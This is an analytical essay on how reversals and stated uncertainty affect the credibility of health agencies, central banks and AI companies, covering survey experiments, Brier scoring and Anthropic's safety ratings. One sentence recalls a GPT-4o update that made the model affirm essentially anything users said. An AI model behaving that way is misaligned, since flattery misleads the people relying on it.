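In the German experiment, the harm also did not depend on how much people had trusted the government beforehand. But in the American surveys of 2022, people who already distrusted health officials were much more likely to attribute the CDC's changes to politics. Prior distrust may affect how people explain a reversal but not, at least in Germany, how much credibility the speaker loses.

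Governments may anticipate this loss. Hartmann and colleagues also compared changes in COVID-19 policy across 65 countries and found that leaders who faced electoral pressure changed their recommendations less often. This comparison was not an experiment, so other differences between the countries could explain the pattern. But if electoral pressure is the cause, punishing reversals can harm the public by giving leaders a reason to stand by advice that new evidence has made outdated.

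Doctors had long told patients to finish every course of antibiotics, but in 2017 some experts argued that this advice was due for revision. In a British study, *Shifting medical guidelines*, Lyons, Merola and Reifler (2020) tested a hypothetical reversal. They showed 1,263 people either the standard advice or a message telling patients to stop when they feel better. Half of each group also read a caveat that medical evidence and guidance may change over time.

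The new advice shifted beliefs about antibiotics by 16% of the scale and intentions by 19%. It had no significant effect on the credibility of doctors and medical researchers, but people who read it were less willing to follow medical researchers' guidelines on other subjects, by 6% of the scale. On a seven-point scale this is about 0.36 points, almost exactly the drop in trustworthiness that Gretton and colleagues found. Apparently, people can still consider experts credible while becoming less willing to follow their next recommendation.

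A study at the University of Minnesota found a similar spillover. People who had seen conflicting health information were less receptive to later advertisements for widely recommended health behaviors, largely because they felt a general backlash against health recommendations and research.

The steady credibility ratings in Britain offer limited reassurance, because Lyons and colleagues told both groups about disagreement over antibiotics in the news. Even those who read the standard advice therefore had a reason to doubt the experts. If perceived conflict harms trust more than changes in advice do, as the American survey of trust in cancer information suggested, comparing the two groups would miss much of the damage. The new advice also matched what many participants already believed. Before reading anything, 53% thought that taking antibiotics for too long encourages resistance, and only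 30% thought that stopping early does. Still, the message worked about equally well on people who started with either view.

The caveat about changing evidence had no detectable effect on beliefs, intentions, credibility or willingness to follow other guidelines. It also failed the researchers' check on whether participants had noticed it, and they concluded that it was probably too subtle. The experiment therefore shows that people can miss a mild caveat, but it doesn't show that a forewarning they notice would fail.

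### The CDC's name before and after a reversal

The CDC's July 2021 reversal of its advice on masks for vaccinated people allowed a different kind of test. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, asked Americans that June, before the reversal, and again in September who should wear masks in indoor public places. Respondents could choose everyone, nobody or only unvaccinated people. A random half saw the words "Following CDC recommendations" in front of the option the agency favored at the time.

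In June, among about 31,000 respondents, naming the CDC raised support for its position by 6 points, from 24% to 30%. In September, among about 33,000, it raised support by 1.5 points, from 68%. In both months the effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans.

This comparison cannot establish that the reversal caused the drop from 6 points to 1.5, because the experiment did not randomize who knew about the reversal and the CDC was recommending a different policy in each survey. Support also had less room to rise in September. In June, naming the CDC won over about 8% of those who would not otherwise have supported its position. In September it won over about 5%, and chance could explain the difference. Some respondents in the comparison group would also have known the CDC's position without being told. There is stronger evidence that naming the CDC still raised support a little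 after the agency had changed its advice twice in under three months.

### Why the results differ

Gretton and colleagues made their forewarning hard to miss. Participants read it by itself, as a comprehension task, just before reading about the changes. In the British experiment, the caveat was part of the health message, so readers had to divide their attention between it and the advice. An ordinary press release is probably closer to the British version, with a warning about future changes near the end, if at all.

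The speakers differed as well. Participants in the American study rated public health authorities, whose job is to follow the evidence, and were asked in the forewarning to take those authorities' point of view. German participants rated the government, which people also judge as a political body. Explaining how science works may help politicians less, because people can accept the explanation and still suspect that politicians changed course for other reasons.

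Gretton and colleagues' result may also have been partly luck. Other attempts to present uncertainty as normal have had weak results. Lyons and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Han and colleagues in which uncertainty about a hypothetical vaccine made people less willing to take it, and telling them that this uncertainty was to be expected did not help. Han and colleagues tried a similar message about COVID-19 in 2021. According to Gretton and colleagues, its reductions in worry and perceived risk were not statistically significant.

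Admitting doubt about the original claim has a better record of protecting trust than giving a general lesson about science. Dries, McDowell and colleagues found in *When evidence changes* that admitting doubt protected trust when findings changed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) describes a similar result by Batteux and colleagues for vaccine effectiveness.

### What the experiments leave out

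Participants in all these experiments answered online, and the samples varied in quality. The British researchers set quotas for age, sex and region, and Baxter-King and colleagues weighted their surveys to match the adult population. Gretton and colleagues' second study accepted only Mechanical Turk workers whose past clients had approved at least 99% of their work. These workers are used to reading instructions carefully, which matters a great deal when the remedy is a 98-word text.

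In these experiments, only minutes passed between the forewarning and the reversal. Health officials might warn in January that their advice could change, then change it in July, when few people will remember the warning. Repeating the warning may help people remember it, but no participant heard it five times, or heard it from someone who had already changed position twice. Repetition could teach people to expect revisions or start to sound like an excuse.

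Most of the outcomes were ratings and intentions. Rafkin and colleagues came closest to measuring conduct, because participants had money at stake in their estimates. After the CDC's announcement in spring 2020, confidence in the agency fell but reported mask-wearing rose, so a drop of a third of a point in trust need not mean that fewer people will follow the advice. In the British experiment, by contrast, credibility held steady but willingness to follow other guidelines fell.

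The experiments by Rafkin and Gretton and their colleagues also mostly concerned changes towards greater caution. Gretton and colleagues note that audiences might judge a change towards less caution more kindly if they think the speaker was being cautious while little was known. But audiences might equally see the change as careless. The British experiment provides only limited evidence on this. Its new advice called for less treatment, but the message justified this as a way to reduce antibiotic resistance, so participants may not have seen the advice as less cautious.

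### From health agencies to AI companies

None of these experiments had a company as the speaker, and there seems to be no published experiment in which an AI company reverses a safety statement. Applying these results to AI companies is therefore an extrapolation.

Reversals probably harm an AI company's credibility as they do a health agency's, because listeners can conclude just as easily that at least one of the two opposite statements was wrong or incomplete. The harm could also spread within a company, as it seems to have spread from Trump to the CDC. A chief executive who plays down a risk and then acknowledges it may make people less willing to believe the technical staff who measured it.

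The benefit of forewarning is less likely to carry over to AI companies, because it depends on a charitable view of the speaker's motives. In the American study, the forewarning came from researchers, who had no advice of their own to defend. Gretton and colleagues suspect that audiences would dismiss it as an excuse if it came from the official who then changed the advice, and they propose that one person give the forewarning and another the new advice. An AI company that forewarns its readers is in the same position as that official, and it also makes money from being believed. The closest equivalent of their proposal would be for an outside evaluator to explain in advance which of the company's risk ratings are likely to change.

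The effect of an endorsement can depend heavily on who gives it. In October 2020, Baxter-King and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to take the same safe and effective vaccine, and varied who endorsed it. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share who said they were likely to take it by 5.5 points, and one from Trump lowered it by 9 points. AI companies could fall anywhere between these extremes, and the same company might persuade investors and put off its critics.

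The content of the forewarning matters too. Gretton and colleagues' message attributes changes in advice to better evidence. This would suit a company that raises a risk rating because new tests have revealed a dangerous ability. It would have been a misleading explanation for Anthropic's August 2026 correction to its biological weapons rating, because the company had failed to notice that its own filters were off. It would also be a poor explanation for dropping a pledge, which is the company's decision and need not follow from any discovery.

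AI companies' audiences also differ from the participants in the COVID-19 experiments, most of whom already knew the advice and its history. Specialists are usually the first to notice when an AI company reverses a safety statement, and a paragraph on how science progresses is unlikely to affect their judgment much.

Even if a general forewarning did work for companies, it would have a drawback. Any company can say "our assessments may change as we learn more" without committing itself to anything, and if saying so softens the reaction to every later reversal, it protects bad assessments along with good ones.

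*From perception to action in public health emergencies* (2026) recommends that health authorities give a more specific forewarning, stating what new evidence would trigger a revision and what people should do differently if it appears. The paper does not test this advice, but the logic applies to companies. If a company writes that it will raise its rating when a model passes a named test, outsiders who learn the result can tell whether it did so. They can also tell when the company changed the rating for some other reason, which a general warning would have helped it hide.

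## Stating how sure a company is

A general forewarning applies to everything a speaker says. A company can instead say how sure it is of a specific claim and what could make that claim wrong. This may affect its credibility when people hear the doubt, and again if the claim turns out to be wrong.

Dries and colleagues measured both effects in an online experiment with 800 people. Participants read a fictitious statement in which a public health authority said that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. In one version the authority expressed no doubt, and in another it called the finding uncertain without saying why. In the other two it explained that the finding was uncertain either because few people had received the vaccine so far or because its patient records were incomplete. All participants rated the authority's trustworthiness before and after learning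 that new data did show a link.

The authority lost less trust if it had stated its uncertainty at the start. Explaining the uncertainty did not appear to do harm, which is useful to know for a company that worries about drawing attention to the weak points of its tests. The participants were mostly young, educated and at ease online. In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Dries called the set-up very artificial and would not conclude that officials would have kept more trust during the pandemic if they had been franker.

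### When a claim fails

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of stating how well a vaccine works. In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. One group read, "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective," along with a promise that it would significantly drive down infections. The other group read that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate and that it would "hopefully" drive down infections. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

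The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. Trust fell in both groups after the bad news, but it fell further among people who had read the confident version, leaving a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. These readers' intention to get vaccinated also fell further.

The true figure of 40% lay outside the cautious representative's range, so both representatives were wrong. The cautious one may have lost less trust simply for being less wrong, since the bottom of the range was 10 points from the truth and the confident representative's figure was 20 points away. The two messages also differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show whether the range, the explanation or the softer promises accounted for most of the difference in trust.

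Confident witnesses, like confident officials, risk losing credibility when they are wrong. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes experiments from 2007 and 2008 in which Tenney and colleagues gave people hypothetical eyewitness testimony. An error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less damage to that of a witness who had sounded unsure. Tenney and colleagues suggest that people presume a speaker's confidence is justified until they see evidence against it.

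### When people first hear the doubt

Many experts fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that how much trust speakers lose depends on how they express the doubt. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or climate change. The unemployment text gave the number of unemployed people in Britain as 1,484,000. Some participants also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

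| Average rating | No uncertainty | Range | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across four experiments with 4,249 people, the range made the number seem less certain but had almost no effect on trust in its source. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number, and it lowered trust in the source by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The researchers also tested a range on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the headline rate thought the rate was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

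Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. The statistic was the share of people in their seventies infected with COVID-19 who needed hospital care, given as about 17% with a range of 10% to 34%. Even this wide range did not lower trust in the people who produced the number, but an unquantified statement of doubt did. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, found that ranges also did little harm to trust when the numbers were forecasts.

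Two reviews suggest that the average effect of stating doubt is close to zero. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually found none. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles and separated the kinds of doubt. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, but reporting disagreement among experts lowered it by 0.12, which fits the American survey on perceived conflict among experts.

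An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions in different people. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) hypothesized that a speaker who expresses doubt about evidence loses more trust the better that evidence fits the listener's beliefs. If so, people who already think AI models are safe may dislike a hedged reassurance, while critics may prefer it to an unhedged one. But van der Bles and colleagues found that people with positive and negative attitudes to immigration reacted similarly to uncertainty in migration figures.

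Some experiments did find that stating uncertainty lowered trust. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans about models that projected the spread of COVID-19. In one, according to Kerr and colleagues, people who saw projected deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Kreps and Kriner wrote that a range may be "more intellectually honest" but erodes public confidence. They asked about trust in scientists in general, while Kerr and colleagues asked about trust in the people who produced the number, which may be why the results differ.

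Kreps and Kriner also found that playing down uncertainty can raise support in the short term. *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), a Cornell University press release, reports that alarming accounts of the worst projections raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%. The gain came mainly from people with less scientific literacy. But Kreps and Kriner warn that later reversals in the projections may shrink such gains or even reduce trust in science.

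Whether a company can put limits on its uncertainty may also affect its credibility. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) found in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* that giving a best and a worst case for sea level rise, such as one foot and four feet, increased confidence in the scientists. But trust declined when the scientists also acknowledged that storms could make the effects worse in ways they could not fully predict. AI companies often face this second kind of uncertainty. For example, Anthropic could not have put a range on the undiscovered lapses it warned of in August 2026.

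Most of these speakers were scientists, statisticians or officials. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes the closest evidence on companies, a study of an acne medicine. Speakers who gave the risk of side effects as a range seemed less credible than those who gave a single figure. When the range was fairly narrow, a local clinician no longer seemed less credible for giving it, but a pharmaceutical company still did. An AI company is more like the pharmaceutical company, since it sells the product whose risks it describes. It may therefore lose more credibility by admitting doubt than the experiments with statisticians suggest.

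Disclosing a drawback is different from expressing doubt, because a company can be sure of bad news. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, found that disclosing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased trust. The study had more than 13,000 participants, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. For an AI company, the equivalent would be losing a customer who still believes its next system card, a benefit that sales figures alone would not show.

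### Whether people learn the outcome

Whether participants learned that the speaker was wrong explains much of the disagreement between these experiments. In the experiments by Dries, Batteux, Tenney and their colleagues, participants did learn this, and speakers who had expressed doubt lost less credibility. Kreps and Kriner found a gain from playing down doubt, but they measured it before any projection had failed.

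Sah and colleagues tested this condition. They asked participants, mostly students, to guess people's weights from photographs showing only the head and shoulders. An adviser, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures, suggested a weight for each person. Confident advisers said they were 95% sure on average, while unsure advisers said they were 30% sure. Each adviser was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five.

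In the first study, all 184 participants learned the true weights. In the second, only some of the 377 participants automatically learned how accurate the adviser was. The table gives average credibility ratings from people who learned the outcome.

| Adviser | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
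| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

In the first study, accurate advisers gained 0.33 points by sounding confident, and inaccurate ones lost 0.61. An adviser that did not know whether it was accurate would therefore gain on average from sounding confident only if its chance of being accurate was above 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.33), or about 65%. The same calculation for the second study gives about 81%. These thresholds are rough, partly because real advisers are rarely always right or always wrong.

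Another group in the second study never learned how accurate the adviser was. These participants rated confident advisers 3.54 and unsure ones 3.20. Whether the advice was right made no difference to the ratings, so even advisers who were always wrong got higher ratings if they were confident. The group also moved their own estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's suggestion, compared with 60% for an unsure adviser.

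A third group could check the advice by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph, but did so only about 22% of the time. Among participants with an unsure adviser, 53% gave up at least one ticket, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. So confidence made people more likely to follow the advice and less likely to check it.

Guessing weights is very different from judging the risk of biological weapons, and the advisers in the study by Sah and colleagues had nothing to sell. But the researchers assigned the feedback at random, so their result is better evidence than a comparison between separate experiments on vaccines and pandemic models.

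When an AI company describes its risks, the general public usually resembles the group without feedback, because it cannot check the tests and most of the feared events have not happened. An overconfident company can therefore gain credibility with the public until specialists find an error and it makes the news.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A speaker is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence should be true. One false claim made with 90% confidence is weak evidence about its calibration, because about one in ten such claims should be false.

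The usual way to score a record of such claims is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. In its common form,

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability that a claim is true, and o is 1 if it turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. A perfect score is 0, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose a company makes twenty claims and three turn out to be false. If it states them all as certain, each true claim adds 0 and each false one adds 1, so its Brier score is 3/20, or 0.15. If it gives each claim a 90% probability, each true claim adds 0.01 and each false one adds 0.81, so its score is 2.60/20, or 0.13. The best score it can get by giving every claim the same probability is 0.1275, at 85%, which is the share of its claims that were true.

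| Confidence stated for every claim | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.13 |
| 85% | 0.1275 |
| 70% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

Too much doubt also costs the company. At 70% it scores no better than if it had claimed certainty, and at 50% it does far worse. The reason is that if a claim is true with probability q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The speaker's choice of words doesn't affect the second term. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so the speaker gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

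A company scores better still if it knows which of its claims are less certain. Suppose it assigns 95% confidence to fourteen claims, all of which turn out true, and 50% to the other six, three of which turn out false. Its score is about 0.077. A company that adds the same caveat to every claim cannot get this improvement, and its readers cannot tell which claims are more likely to be wrong.

A record of twenty claims can reveal gross overconfidence, but it is too short to tell 85% accuracy from 90%. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, three or more will fail about 32% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, three or more will fail in only about one in a thousand such records.

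Readers of a statistics blog tried a similar check in *Hey, let's check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts* (2020), using a map that compared a model's forecasts for US states with what happened. If 95% intervals are accurate, only two or three of fifty states should fall outside them, and one reader thought the map looked very different from that. Another pointed out that states with few people and few deaths are easy to forecast. A company could similarly make its record look better by including many claims that were never in doubt.

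### What the wording of risk levels commits a company to

AI companies seldom state their safety claims in a form that anyone could score. Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons rules out a risk of zero but sets no upper limit. When Anthropic corrected the rating to "low", readers could see that its estimate had risen, but not whether it had doubled or increased tenfold.

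Putting a number on the risk rating would make its meaning clearer, but Mowshowitz's point that a year without catastrophe proves little would still hold. If "very low" meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and "low" meant 1% (both numbers are invented), the chance of a year without catastrophe would be 99.9% for "very low" and 99% for "low". It would take about 77 such years to double the odds in favor of "very low". Nobody can use catastrophes to check how well calibrated a company is, and a good record on its other claims is only indirect evidence about its catastrophe rating.

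Anthropic's jailbreak goal was better worded, since it had a date and a stated confidence. The company's reported success could count towards its record, but nobody outside the company knows what probability "moderate confidence" means. The success would enter the Brier score's average as 0.16 if the phrase means 60%, but as only 0.04 if it means 80%.

Anthropic called its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold for faster AI progress "uncertain". This is the kind of unquantified statement that did the most harm in the experiments by van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues. Readers can't tell from it whether the company thinks it has a 5% or a 45% chance of being wrong. If they later learned that the model did meet the threshold, the wording would support calling the assessment either a serious error or an honest near miss.

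Readers may overlook smaller hedges. Van der Bles and colleagues found that adding "estimated" or "around" to a number did not make people think it was less certain. Readers probably also pass over phrases such as "we believe" and "we estimate", which are common in company documents. If a statement turns out to be wrong, the company can then point to a phrase that few people took as a hedge at the time.

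A company may reasonably object that its evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 0.1%. It could instead give a range, or put numbers on narrower claims that people can check later. For example, it could state the probability that outside testers will get past a filter within six months, or that its next risk report will contain a higher rating. Comparing these forecasts with what happened would show how far to trust the company when it calls a risk "very low", even though they don't cover the risks that people care about most.

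### The grey zone

Sometimes the available evidence does not show whether a model's risk is low or high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biological weapons as an example. Its models now pass most of the tests of biological knowledge that it can run quickly and easily. As a result, it wrote in February 2026, "we can no longer make a strong argument that risks are low". But passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risks are high either, because making a weapon takes more than correct answers to questions.

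The tests were more useful when models failed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model would pass a test 99% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time, and that a company initially sees a 30% chance that its model is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers that chance to about 4%, but a pass raises it only to about 32%. A company can therefore use an easy test to support a claim that a model is safe, but hardly to support a claim that it is dangerous, and it learns almost nothing from the test once every new model passes.

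Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, which involves real laboratory work rather than written questions, but the results were still ambiguous. Harder tests like this also take longer, and more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so the results are partly out of date.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, required stricter safeguards for a model that crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. That month, the company activated its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for the relevant models. These safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, included automatic filters on users' messages and the model's answers. Anthropic puts such safeguards in place when a model has clearly approached a threshold, even if the company cannot tell whether the model has crossed it, and describes this approach as precautionary.

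The decision therefore did not commit Anthropic to the view that the model was dangerous. In the example above, a 32% chance of danger is far too low for a company to say that its model is dangerous, but easily high enough to justify filters at reasonable cost. If Anthropic later learned that the models of May 2025 could not have helped anyone build a weapon, its decision would still have been sensible, and its claim that it could not make a strong case for low risk could still have been true. A reader who thought the safeguards meant the model was dangerous would wrongly count this as a false alarm.

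A company that admits doubt also persuades fewer people to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it convince governments and other companies to take precautions. Instead, it found that its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case", which was one reason it later rewrote the policy. Exaggerating the danger might have persuaded more people for a while, as the alarming accounts of pandemic models did.

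Anthropic published its "very low but not negligible" rating in February 2026, the same month it described the grey zone. The two statements can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because risk reports take account of safeguards, while the grey zone concerns what the models could do without them. The rating therefore depended on the filters working. Anthropic could have no more confidence in the rating than in the filters, which were off on its contractor platforms at the time.

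A single overall rating doesn't show which assumptions it depends on. If a low rating needs three independent assumptions to hold, and a company is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 86% sure that all three hold. If Anthropic had listed its assumptions and its confidence in each, readers would have known that the rating depended on filters running everywhere, and someone with access to the contractor platforms might have noticed that the filters weren't running there.

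### Hedges that nobody can refute

Critics can fairly object that hedges, like general forewarnings, protect bad assessments as well as good ones. A company that says a risk is "probably low, though much remains unknown" can quote the first half if no harm occurs and the second half if it does.

This is a good objection to vague wording, but it is weaker against numbers. If a company gives a claim a 60% probability, the outcome of that claim alone cannot prove the company wrong. Over many claims, however, its error can be measured. In the example of twenty claims, a company that always said 50% would score 0.25, which is worse than if it had falsely claimed to be certain of everything.

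Ranges need the same scrutiny, because a speaker can make one so wide that it is unlikely to be wrong. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation repeatedly revised its forecast of American COVID-19 deaths in spring 2020. Think Global Health's *Uncertainty and the COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that, although the forecasts had shifted upwards, the institute's 26 May estimate still fell within the range it had given on 30 March, but acknowledges that some of the ranges were broad. The overlap counts in the forecasters' favor, but a narrower range that also held would have counted for more.

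Ordinary readers are unlikely to penalize a wide range. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of their range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. A company could therefore give a range too wide to be useful and still get most of the goodwill that comes with giving one, and only someone who compares ranges with outcomes would notice.

Expressing doubt can also serve a speaker's interests. Dries told Undark that various groups have strategically used uncertainty to sow distrust in the evidence on climate change, as the historian Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues have shown. The Microbiologist's *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines* reports that messages stressing uncertainty about vaccines lowered trust in the CDC and made people more likely to endorse science-denial strategies. An AI company that opposes a new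 law could similarly exaggerate how little anyone knows about the risks, which would be as badly calibrated as exaggerating its models' safety.

Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether repeatedly communicating uncertainty affects trust. If Anthropic calls the same assessment uncertain in each of its regular risk reports, readers may stop noticing or conclude that the company isn't trying to find out.

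When a company writes that it does not know whether a model could help build a weapon, the question may be too hard for even a careful company to answer, or the company may have been careless and run only the easy tests. Readers could not tell which by learning later what the model could do. An outside reviewer with access to the tests could, by judging whether the company could have obtained better evidence when it wrote the statement.

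## Dating claims and keeping old versions

Readers can check a safety claim with a stated probability only if they know which model, dangers and period it covers. If a company writes only that it is 90% sure its model is safe, outsiders cannot score the claim. They also cannot tell whether the company's next statement contradicts it or is about something else.

### The parts of a checkable claim

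A checkable claim needs a date, and preferably both the date the company ran its tests and the date it published the result. Dates also make small failures visible. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests every three months, so Anthropic could report in October 2024 that it had finished one round three days late.

A safety claim has to name the exact version of the model, because developers change models without renaming them. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) recalls that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 in ways that made it affirm essentially anything users told it, then rolled the updates back. A claim made about "GPT-4o" that March would have described a model that behaved differently a month later.

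The company should also say what it measured and which result would prove it wrong, which can be hard to do clearly. Version 3.0 of the RSP set a threshold at AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the pace at which AI improves or only doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. The two can differ greatly, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, and without the clarification readers would not have known which meaning applied.

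An old reassurance can stay on a website for years and still look current, so a claim needs an expiry date or an event that ends it. An event can also require a company to publish a new assessment. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage by any later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company also needs to archive its earlier wording, because otherwise it can edit a claim after the fact and only people who saved a copy will notice.

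Take a typical vague claim: "Our new model poses very low risk of helping anyone build a biological weapon." With invented details, a checkable version might read:

> We are 90% confident that Model A, version 2.1, with its biology filters on, gives people without laboratory training little help with the ten tasks in our laboratory trial. "Little help" means that their success rate is less than 10 percentage points above that of people who use only a search engine. We ran the trial in January 2027 and published this claim on 1 March 2027. It covers our public app but not our staff or contractor platforms. It lapses on 1 September 2027, or earlier if we update the model, if the filters fail for more than a day, or if anyone shows us a jailbreak that defeats them. Our archive page has all earlier versions of this claim.

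An outside group could repeat this trial and get a different result. The claim is much narrower than the original, and the company would still have to argue that success in the trial is evidence about real weapons. Some details may be too dangerous to publish, since a list of tested tasks could guide an attacker.

If a safety claim lapses under a stated condition, readers will learn of the lapse promptly only if somebody checks for that condition. The filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off for about eleven months before the company noticed, so a promise to withdraw its rating if the filters failed would not have helped readers at the time. It would have made clear afterwards that the rating no longer held.

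### The Bank of England's unemployment threshold

Central banks have long made dated and conditional statements. Through forward guidance, they tell the public how they expect to set interest rates so that households, firms and investors can plan.

On 7 August 2013 the Bank of England announced that it did not intend to raise its main interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Unemployment was then 7.8%, and the Bank expected the fall to take about three years. It said any of three developments would cancel this guidance: a forecast that inflation would be 2.5% or higher 18 to 24 months later, signs that people no longer expected inflation to stay under control, or a threat to financial stability that regulators could not otherwise contain.

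Unemployment fell far faster than the Bank had forecast. It averaged 7.1% in the three months to November 2013 and 6.9% in the three months to February 2014. In February 2014 the Bank replaced the threshold with vaguer guidance about spare capacity in the economy.

The Bank had in effect made a pledge and a forecast together, and only the forecast was wrong. Carney had stressed that the Bank would reconsider rates at 7%, not automatically raise them, and it did not raise them until November 2017. He still drew criticism. In June 2014, after he hinted that rates might rise sooner than investors expected, the MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend".

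The threshold was precise but a poor measure of what the Bank cared about. Unemployment fell while productivity and wages stayed weak, so the economy was not ready for higher rates when unemployment reached the threshold for considering them. AI companies have had the same problem with tests of biological knowledge, which models passed before anyone could say whether those models were dangerous.

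### The Federal Reserve's "transitory" inflation

In April 2021 the US Federal Reserve stated that inflation had risen "largely reflecting transitory factors", but did not say how long "transitory" was. Consumer prices were then rising at about 4% a year. On 30 November the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, told senators that it was probably time to retire the word. He said the Fed had used it to mean that inflation would not leave a permanent mark, whereas many people had taken it to mean that inflation would soon end. Annual inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022.

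By June 2023 inflation was back to 3%, and some economists argued that it had been transitory after all. Their argument is defensible under Powell's definition. A claim that inflation would be below 3% by the end of 2022 would have indisputably failed on a known date.

In Gallup's April polls, the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in Powell on the economy fell from 55% in 2021 to 43% in 2022 and 36% in 2023. Confidence in President Biden on the economy fell by a similar amount, so anger at prices, rather than a judgment on one word, probably caused much of the decline.

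Although the Fed's forecasts for the year ahead lost credibility, people mostly went on believing its promise to bring inflation down. In the University of Michigan's survey, households continued to expect inflation of about 3% over the next five to ten years, even when actual inflation reached three times that. An AI company could similarly misjudge one model without the public concluding that it had given up on safety.

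### Dates against conditions

The Fed has tried tying its guidance to dates and to economic conditions. In August 2011 it said it expected to keep its rate near zero "at least through mid-2013", and it later moved the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. In December 2012 it dropped dates and said it expected to keep the rate near zero while unemployment was above 6.5%, provided that inflation stayed under control.

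A date alone does not tell people why a central bank chose it. *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) examined professional forecasts from the period when the Fed included dates in its guidance. Some forecasters took a later date as a sign of a weaker economy, and others as a sign of more generous policy. Similarly, when a company postpones a safety deadline without giving a reason, readers can't tell whether the work proved harder or the company cares less about it.

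*Can more public information raise uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) compared several countries and found that a central bank's forward guidance generally made bond yields react less to economic news, a sign that investors relied on what the bank had told them. Guidance with a date in the near future made yields react more. This is evidence against short-dated promises, but not against dates in general.

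Two central banks each gave both a date and a condition, with very different results. In April 2009 the Bank of Canada committed to holding its rate at 0.25% until the end of June 2010, conditional on the outlook for inflation. When inflation proved stronger, it withdrew the commitment and raised the rate on 1 June, a month early. In February 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia said it would not raise its rate until inflation was sustainably within its target range, which it did not expect before 2024. It raised the rate in May 2022.

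Many Australians had heard a promise about 2024 and taken out mortgages relying on it. The governor, Philip Lowe, apologized to them that November, and the bank's review of its guidance acknowledged that the date had drawn more attention than the conditions. The Canadian bank missed its date by a month and the Australian bank by more than a year and a half, which may explain most of the difference. But the Australian case suggests that conditions protect a speaker only if the audience remembers them, and that people remember a year more easily than a condition about inflation.

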